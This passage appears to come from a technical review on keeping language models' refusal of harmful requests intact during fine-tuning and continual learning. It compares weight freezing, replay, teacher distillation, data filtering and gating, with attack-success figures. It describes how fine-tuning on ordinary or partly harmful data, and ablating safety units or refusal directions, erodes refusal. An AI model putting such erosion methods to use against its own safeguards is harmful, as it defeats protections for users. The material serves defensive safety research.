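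Independent evidence suggests that the middle of the network is important for refusal. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, scaled the weights of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20% and counted how many refusals changed. The most sensitive layer was the 13th in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the 18th in Qwen2.5. They tested only layers from the 11th upwards, so the bottom six could also be important.

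The layer with the strongest influence on refusal may not be the best one to freeze. If the 13th layer is frozen, training the layers below it still changes its input, and the layers above can still override its output. Freezing from the bottom up at least keeps the input to the frozen layers unchanged.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What was frozen | New training data | Harmful requests not refused, without and with freezing |
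|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights, scattered | 10 Alpaca examples | 53% → 23% |
| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights, scattered | 100 Alpaca examples | 94% → 89% |
| Kim and colleagues | Important safety weights, scattered | School mathematics | 20.8% → 9.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Bottom 6 layers | 10 "obedient agent" examples | 99.8% → 1.2% |
| *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* | A middle band of layers | Harmful requests with answers | 91–99% → 81–88% |

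The results conflict partly because the experiments used different amounts of data. Freezing helped in both experiments that used ten examples, but Wei and colleagues found that the benefit had nearly disappeared at 100. The strong result for freezing the bottom six layers comes from a test with only ten examples, so it may also weaken with more data. The most useful missing experiment would freeze those layers and train on 100 or 5,000 ordinary examples.

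The number of examples isn't the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues trained for three passes through a set of mathematics problems and still saw a benefit. Their data was much less damaging. Even among ordinary examples, some weaken refusal much more than others. When Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Alpaca examples, its ASR on HarmBench rose from 3.5% to 18.5%. With the 1,000 examples their method ranked as most damaging, it rose to 39.0%. Two studies that both use "ordinary data" may therefore weaken refusal by very different amounts.

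The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. Wei and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, whether or not it contained anything harmful, and their unprotected model reached 94% after 100 Alpaca examples. Qi and colleagues, using a stricter judge, had measured only 16.1% for the same model after a full pass through Alpaca, though the training settings may also have differed. With SPPFT, Llama-3.1-8B produced less harmful content without refusing more, so the two kinds of measure can give different results.

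It remains unclear whether it is better to freeze scattered weights or whole layers. A good reason to prefer complete bottom layers is that their output cannot drift. But no experiment here compares the two on the same model, data and judge. Such a comparison would also need a control that freezes an equal number of random weights.

A test of freezing would also need to report how well the model learns new tasks. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Safe Delta, which edits the weights after training, had an average attack success rate of 5.6%, among the lowest in the study. But much of that safety came from undoing what the model had learned, and its mathematics accuracy was 19.8%, compared with 41.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

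### Choosing better what to freeze

A fixed choice of frozen weights might fail because different weights become important as training goes on. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, designed a method called Evolving Parameter Isolation, which updates the choice during training. For each weight it keeps a running average of the squared gradient $g_t^2$:

$$S_t = 0.99\,S_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t^2$$

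It rescales these scores within each layer because some layers have larger gradients than others. Every 500 steps, it freezes the 1% of weights that now score highest and unfreezes any that have dropped out of that group.

In Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the first and last sets of frozen weights fell to 44.7%, measured as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. If the two sets were the same size, about 62% of the original weights were still frozen at the end and 38% had been replaced. The paper says that more than half were replaced, but that doesn't follow from this overlap.

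The method scored better than a fixed frozen set on mathematics, logic, coding and conversation. On a common 10-point scale, Llama-3-8B averaged 7.68 with a fixed set and 7.98 with the full method. But rescaling within layers raised the fixed set's average to 7.82, so moving the frozen set accounts for only about half of the gain.

Lin and colleagues didn't test refusal. Their method scores weights using gradients on the current training data, so if that data contains no harmful requests, a weight that matters only for refusal will tend to get a low score and stay free to change. To protect refusal, a developer would have to calculate the scores on stored refusals instead, much as SafeAnchor does when it updates its sensitive directions.

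The problem may also lie in treating each weight separately. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of two weights, 3 and 1. Freezing the first doesn't protect the sum, because training can change the second from 1 to −2 and reduce the sum from 4 to 1. A better method would describe the pair by its sum and difference, freeze the sum at 4 and train the difference. Training could then change the weights to 5 and −1, for example, without affecting refusal.

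Kim and colleagues' own method, WSR-Tune, applies this idea to whole weight matrices. It collects the inputs that each layer receives on harmful requests and refusals, as the columns of a matrix $H$, and finds the main directions in which they vary:

$$HH^{\top} = U\Sigma U^{\top}, \qquad \widetilde W = WU$$

The columns of $U$ are those directions, and $\widetilde W$ holds the same weights as $W$ in the new coordinates. The method freezes the 10% of entries in $\widetilde W$ to which the safety loss is most sensitive and trains the others, keeping the coordinates fixed throughout.

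For Llama-2-7B-Chat, this lowered the average ASR to 6.9%, compared with 9.2% for freezing ordinary weights, but mathematics accuracy also fell, from 40.4% to 39.0%. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from freezing important weights at all, and the new coordinates added a smaller gain. ASR fell much more in Llama-2-13B-Chat, from 10.0% to 1.4%, than in Gemma-2-9B, from 5.4% to 5.0%. The main experiments used a single random seed, so small differences may not be reliable.

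It's also unclear how much of WSR-Tune's effect comes from freezing. With only 1% of the entries frozen, ASR was 6.8%, about the same as with 10% frozen. Perhaps a very small part of each matrix carries most of what matters for refusal. But changing coordinates also changes how the training program scales its steps, and this alone might protect refusal. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would separate the two explanations.

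### Making refusal less concentrated

All these methods are meant to protect the parts that refusal depends on. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) instead try to make refusal depend less on any small part of the model. Their method, ABS-Align, finds the hidden units whose activity differs most between harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. It freezes these units and switches them off a few at a time, starting with the most important, while training the rest of the model to prefer safe responses. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of the original units. The method then switches them back on, so the model has both the old mechanism and the new one.

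The researchers attacked the finished models by searching again for safety units and switching them off. They scored each response from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer). For each request, they kept the most harmful response from five rounds of the attack.

| Model | Original | After ABS-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 |
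| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 |

Switching off the right units was important. In control runs, the same training on Gemma reached only 0.52 with nothing switched off and 0.50 with random units switched off. The side effects were small on most tests. Over-refusal rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed the same or fell in the other models. The largest loss on a general test was 3.7 points.

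Those attacks remove parts of a model, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights at once. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the threats they consider, so ABS-Align's effect on safety erosion is unknown. A second mechanism could keep working after later training damages the first, but both depend on weights that later training can change, so they might also fail together.

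## What must be added to growth for refusal to carry over?

Freezing weights preserves what they already do, but it doesn't teach refusal to the weights that are still being trained. That requires a training signal, for example from stored refusals or a teacher model. Researchers have tested several such signals on models that stay the same size or gain only LoRA adapters.

### Refusal as the first task

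*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, December 2025) treats safety as a continual-learning problem with two tasks. The model first learns to refuse, then learns from whatever data a customer uploads to a fine-tuning service. The service controls the training but not the data.

They used three models: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. For the first task, each model learned from 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that only look harmful. The second task was school mathematics, judging whether film reviews were positive, or Python programming. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three collections of harmful requests. These are the LLaMA2-7B results after training on harmless customer data:

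| Method | Maths: ASR | Maths: accuracy | Reviews: ASR | Reviews: accuracy | Code: ASR | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Merging (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
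| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

DER stores harmful requests $x$ with their refusals, along with the scores $z$ that the safety-trained model gave to every possible token at each position. During the new training it minimises

$$L_{\text{DER}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \big\rVert^2$$

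averaged over the stored examples, where $f_\theta(x)$ holds the current model's scores. The second term grows whenever the model starts to treat a stored harmful request differently from before.

LwF stores no refusals. It compares the current model with the safety-trained one on the customer's own examples:

$$L_{\text{LwF}} = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

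Here $x$ is a customer example and $h$ is the model's last internal state, from which it calculates the scores for the next token. This worked surprisingly well, given that the harmless data contained nothing to refuse. But the penalty acts on the same examples the model is learning from, which may be why LwF had the lowest accuracy on mathematics.

A-GEM uses stored refusals only as a check. It computes the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ of the loss on those refusals, and if the customer's gradient $g_{\text{new}}$ points against it, removes the conflicting part:

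$$g_{\text{new}} \leftarrow g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

MagMax acts after training. For each weight, it compares the total change from the pretrained model after the first task with the total change after the second, and keeps the larger change.

A sixth method, Refresh Learning, replays stored refusals and makes the model forget some details before each step. It kept ASR at or below 0.2% on all three tasks, but accuracy on film reviews fell to 87.3%. The three methods that used stored refusals during the new training all kept ASR below 2% and needed few examples, only 250 for mathematics.

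Alssum and colleagues did not include a growing architecture in their comparison. They used the same kind of adapter in every run, so the 65.5-point gap between plain fine-tuning and DER on mathematics came from the training signal.

### When the customer's data is partly harmful

The researchers then repeated the training with harmful requests and answers making up 10% of the customer's data. On mathematics, ASR ended at 76.7% with plain fine-tuning, 2.3% with DER and 2.7% with LwF, and rose to 16.6% with A-GEM. A-GEM can block a step that conflicts with refusal, but it has no term that pulls the model back once some refusal is lost, whereas DER pulls the model back throughout training.

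With more harmful data, LwF failed suddenly:

| Harmful share of the mathematics data | Plain fine-tuning | LwF | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

The researchers suggest that copying a teacher becomes difficult when the new data is very unlike the data the teacher learned from. The 10% figure for LwF also needs checking. Its ASRs on the three tasks are 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% in both the harmless and the 10% harmful tests, which suggests a copying error. LwF probably does help at the 10% level, because its ASRs after mathematics training were 12.5% in Mistral and 11.1% in Gemma, far below the 83.7% and 78.8% of plain fine-tuning. But Mistral's mathematics accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.6%.

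DER was more reliable than LwF, but it refused more harmless requests. After training with 10% harmful data, it refused 8.9–16.1% of them, depending on the task, compared with 1.4–3.0% for LwF and about 1% for plain fine-tuning. Reducing DER's stored examples from 250 to 50 raised its ASR on mathematics only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### Learning from refusals or copying the original

As described earlier, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (October 2026) used stored examples in two ways, by training on the stored answers and by copying the original model's scores. Their full experiment tested every combination of the two. The loss was

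$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \beta\,L_{\text{examples}} + \alpha\,\big\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\text{original}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each set to 0 or 1. The second term rewards the stored answers and the third rewards agreement with the frozen original. The store held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers, and they mixed all 500 into the 5,000 examples of each new task.

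They used the same code, summarisation and science tasks as before, and ran all four combinations on three of the six possible orders. These are the average results:

| Added signal | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: ASR | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Neither | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Examples | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
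| Original's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

The over-refusal figures come from OR-Bench-hard for Mistral and from the easier XSTest for Llama, because the original Llama already refused most OR-Bench-hard prompts.

Copying the original model's scores is the same basic method as DER, but it left Mistral with an ASR of 46.7%, while *Unforgotten Safety* reports 0.5% for LLaMA2-7B. Much of this difference comes from the starting models. Alssum and colleagues had just trained theirs to refuse, whereas this Mistral already complied with half the harmful requests, and copying its scores preserves that compliance along with its refusals.

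The researchers also ran the combined method on all six orders. ASR averaged 7.4% in Mistral and 1.1% in Llama, far lower than after plain training. Task order also mattered much less, with Llama's ASR ending between 0.8% and 2.1%. The models learned the new tasks about equally well with every signal, so the main drawback was over-refusal. Changing the store to equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points and raised ASR by 1 to 6 points, but the team tested this on only two orders.

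They also looked inside the models for a refusal direction, the difference between the average internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests:

$$r = \text{average activity on harmful} - \text{average activity on harmless}$$

In Mistral, copying the original model's scores left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the old direction of 0.976. The similarity fell to 0.718 after learning from examples and to 0.737 after plain training. Those two methods rotated the direction by nearly the same amount, but one model ended with an ASR of 1.0% and the other with 69.6%, so checking whether the old direction survives is a poor test of safety.

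In a second test, the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction from its activity. This eliminated 71% of refusals in the Llama model that had copied scores, but only 6% in the one that had learned from examples. The second model may have learned another way to refuse, although the researchers point out that a different direction or layer could still explain the result. If a model can learn another way to refuse, a new column might also learn to refuse without reproducing the old column's mechanism.

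### Leaving out the damaging examples

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (April 2026) uses neither stored refusals nor a teacher. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues instead filtered the new data. For each example $i$, they measured the size of its gradient:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla L_i(\theta) \rVert$$

A large $G_i$ means that training on the example would change the model a lot. In a first test, they fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, the collection of ordinary instructions, chosen either by gradient size or at random. Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, to 12.7% with random examples and to 5.8% with medium gradients. The ranking was the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

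The high-gradient examples looked harmless. Many were classification or short-answer questions, and answers in this group averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the medium-gradient group. A chat model that normally writes full replies has to change a lot to answer so briefly. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so changing how answers begin might also weaken refusals, but the researchers did not test this.

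Their method first drops examples with an unusually high or low loss, then trains on the 20% of each batch closest to the median gradient. They tested it on four data sets in sequence: ordinary instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The figures are ASRs averaged over the stages:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
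| Random 20% of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium-gradient 20% | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Training on fewer examples reduces the damage by itself, so random selection serves as a control. Filtering reduced the damage more than random selection did in all three models. Limiting the size of large gradients instead of removing the examples that produced them helped little, lowering Qwen2.5's ASR only to 31.2%. Filtering increased computation by 51%, and the experiment did not measure over-refusal.

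O-LoRA, which keeps a separate adapter for each task, is the closest method to a growing network in this comparison. It did much better here than in the SafeAnchor experiments, where it prevented only about a tenth of the loss in the combined safety score. On HarmBench, it lowered Llama's average ASR from 27.8% to 10.0%, while filtering lowered it to 5.0%. The studies used different training data and measures, so it isn't clear why the results differ. O-LoRA also learned less in one model, Qwen2.5, where its average task score was 55.7, compared with 59.1 for plain LoRA.

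The paper suggests combining filtering with architectural constraints such as O-LoRA's. That is a proposal, as the researchers tested each only by itself.

### Replaying refusals into the new column

The simplest addition to a progressive network would be to train each new column on stored refusals as well as the new task. As explained earlier, each training step changes the lateral weight from an old harm feature by $-\eta\,\delta\,h$, where $h$ is the strength of the feature. If the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and the slope $\delta$ is −0.5, meaning that a larger input to the receiving unit would reduce the loss, the weight rises by 0.0005 on a harmless example with $h = 0.01$. On a stored harmful request with $h = 2$, it rises by 0.1, 200 times as much. Replaying stored refusals therefore trains the new column to refuse and produces large updates to the weights from the old features that help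 it do so.

Growth might make this easier than replay in an ordinary model, because the old feature can't drift while the new column learns to read it, and the column doesn't have to learn to recognise harm from scratch. The column might then need fewer stored refusals, or mistake fewer harmless requests for harmful ones. These are predictions from the design that nobody appears to have tested.

The closest evidence comes from *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), which compared training refusal in a LoRA adapter with training it in all the weights. Training all the weights on safety examples alone made models much harder to attack but badly damaged their general performance. Training the adapter brought the attack success rate close to zero on unfamiliar attacks, with little loss of general performance. So when training includes refusals, confining the change to added weights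 can protect the model's other abilities. But the experiment trained refusal into the adapter last, so it doesn't show whether refusal would survive further learning.

Similarly, Morrison and colleagues trained an expert on safety data. It raised their model's HarmBench score sharply, but they did not vary replay and growth separately.

Growth and replay have been combined for other skills. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in mathematics, web search, online shopping tasks and instruction following. When they trained one model on these in turn, its score on a search test fell from 45.2 to 14.6 after the shopping stage. Their method first replays good examples from several tasks, then trains LoRA experts for each stage and uses a router to combine them. They report that this substantially reduces forgetting. However, their pipeline puts safety training after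 all the other stages, so the model doesn't have to retain refusal while learning the other skills.

*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) also adds parameters repeatedly, then consolidates what they have learned into a small set of experts chosen by a router. It aims to retain knowledge.

### The original as a permanent teacher

A developer could also use the frozen first column as a teacher. For harmful requests, training would penalise any difference between the new column's output probabilities and the old column's:

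$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,D\big(F^{(1)}(x),\, F^{(2)}(x)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference and $x$ is a harmful request. This exact design is only a proposal, but researchers have tested the principle on an ordinary model.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, repaired models after a customer's data had taught them both a useful skill and harmful behaviour. The repaired model learned from two frozen teachers. The original model taught it how to respond to harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model taught it the new task. These are the results for database queries, when the harmful training and the repair both used the model's normal chat format:

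| Model | Original ASR | ASR after harmful training | ASR after repair | Task accuracy, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 62.1% | 2.4% | 61.1% → 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 61.6% | 7.9% | 69.6% → 69.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 63.3% | 5.3% | 69.3% → 68.9% |

The repaired models refused about as well as their originals, but not always better. In a minimal format without the usual chat markers, the original Llama complied with 18.6% of harmful requests and a repaired version with 20.1%. The experiments measured attack success rate and task performance, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown. The repair also came after the damage, whereas a growing network would use the teacher while learning.

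*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) uses a teacher during fine-tuning. The teacher is a separate model trained beforehand to refuse harmful requests. It supplies refusal probabilities for the student to copy and removes harmful examples from the customer's data.

The choice of requests on which the student learns to copy its teacher also matters. According to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), copying a teacher on harmless tasks can itself weaken a student's refusals. LwF compared the student with its teacher only on the customer's data and still did well when that data was harmless, perhaps because the teacher was an earlier version of the student. A developer who wants to preserve refusal should also train the student to copy the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

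A developer can save a copy of any model to use as a teacher, so having a teacher does not require growth. But growth means that using the teacher takes less extra computation. The first column of a progressive network already runs on every input to supply features to the later columns, so getting its output as well adds little.

The teacher doesn't always have to be the original model, either. Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, trained a small model on five domains in turn, including safety. Without replay, its average score on 14 tests ended 6.2 points below that of a model trained on all five domains together. Replaying earlier prompts with the previous stage's model as teacher recovered 5.8 of those points. A final repair stage, taught by saved copies from every stage, recovered 5.9, so keeping every old version made little difference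 to the average.

A model can score well on that average and still fail to refuse harmful requests. One method in Qiu's comparison merged separately trained models stage by stage and beat every trained version on the 14 tests. But a judge rated only 19.6% of its responses to one set of harmful requests as safe.

A permanent teacher could matter more over a long sequence. Suppose each new model keeps 98% of its teacher's refusals and learns no others. If each model teaches the next, five rounds leave

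$$0.98^5 \approx 90.4\%$$

of the original refusals. If the original teaches every round, each new model keeps 98%. The 98% is invented, but the example shows how an exact reference can prevent small losses from adding up. It can't teach refusals that the original never learned, including those that a new domain makes necessary.

### A gate with replay behind it

The gate proposed earlier would send harmful requests back to the original column. Existing gates with LoRA adapters mostly work the other way round, by switching safety on. In *SafeRI* (2026), a model that reads images and text has an adapter trained to steer it away from harmful responses. At each token, a detector sets a gate $g$ to 0 or 1:

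$$W_g = W + g\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $r$ set the adapter's scale. When the detector detects no danger, $g$ is 0 and the model generates its next token exactly as the frozen original would. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a similar adapter but sets its strength once per request, on a continuous scale. An earlier design, *MoGU* (2024), mixes the outputs of two adapters, one trained to comply and the other to refuse.

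To protect refusal in a growing model, a developer could attach the gate to the new task's adapter instead. A layer would compute

$$h = W_0x + (1-g)\,BAx$$

with $g = 1$ for harmful requests. Closing off the adapter would restore the original model's behaviour, including its refusals. *HyperSafe*'s gate gives a fixed refusal instead, so returning requests to the original column remains a proposal.

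Replay would make such a system less dependent on the gate. In the earlier invented example, the old column complied with 1% of harmful requests and the new one with 60%, so the gate had to catch 98.3% to keep the total at 2%. Suppose replay lowers the new column's rate to 5%. If the gate catches a share $c$, then

$$\text{ASR} = c \times 1\% + (1-c) \times 5\%$$

and it needs to catch only 75% to reach the same total. Even a gate that caught 29% would leave the ASR at 3.8%. This assumes that the requests the gate misses are no harder than average for the new column to refuse. In practice both might fail on the same unfamiliar requests, particularly in a new domain.

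| Addition to a progressive network | Closest test | Status of the full combination |
|---|---|---|
| Stored refusals in each new column | Replay with LoRA adapters | Proposal |
| Original column as permanent teacher | Repair of fine-tuned models | Proposal |
| Gate that returns harmful requests to the original | *HyperSafe*, which refuses them directly | Proposal |
| Filtered data with separate adapters | Each tested alone | Proposal |

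### Does growth add anything to replay?

Growth gives a developer fresh weights for the new task and an exact copy of the old model. A saved checkpoint could replace that copy, either as a teacher or behind a gate.

The extra capacity might help when a model of fixed size would have to learn a long sequence of tasks and keep rehearsing refusals. The experiments so far show little sign that capacity was the problem. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept Llama's average attack success rate at 1.1% over three tasks by replaying 500 examples, without enlarging the final model or noticeably hurting its new skills. Over-refusal was the harder problem, and it isn't obvious that more weights would solve it.

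### The missing experiment

The most useful test would start with one safety-tuned model and train fixed-size and grown versions of it, each with and without replay. In each round, the grown versions would freeze everything learned so far and train a new column with lateral connections, while the fixed-size versions would train the same number of weights inside the original network. The columns would have to be narrow, because a full copy of the network would be too large to match. For example, if the original model had seven billion weights, each version could train 200 million weights per round, including any lateral weights.

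All four versions should see the same new examples and make the same number of updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado included a version of plain training that matched their replay runs in this way, and its average ASR differed from that of ordinary plain training by up to 3.3 points. A fifth version, with new columns but no lateral connections, would show whether old features help the new column refuse.

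The sequence should cover at least five domains, such as medicine, law, programming, finance and chemistry, in several orders. Without replay, the order of domains changed Llama's final ASR by more than 30 points, so a single sequence could easily give a misleading result. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

At first, the newest column should answer every request, because a gate could hide the fact that the column had never learned to refuse. The researchers could then add a gate in a separate test. After each round, they should measure:

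- ASR on general harmful requests and on harmful requests about the new domain
- over-refusal on harmless requests that look unsafe, including some from the new domain
- skill in the new domain and in all the earlier ones
- the refusal margin, which may shrink before the model stops refusing

The tests should also vary the amount of replay, perhaps using 0, 10, 50 and 500 stored examples. If 500 examples bring the fixed-size model's ASR close to zero, the grown model can't do much better on that measure, but it could still need fewer examples or refuse fewer harmless requests. The tests would need more than the usual 240 harmful requests, because with 240, ASRs of 2% and 4% differ by only about five responses.

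If the grown model without replay lost refusals as quickly as the fixed-size one, access to the old column's features would not be enough to carry refusal over. If both models kept their refusals equally well with the same replay, and over-refused equally often, a developer would have little reason to grow the model for safety.
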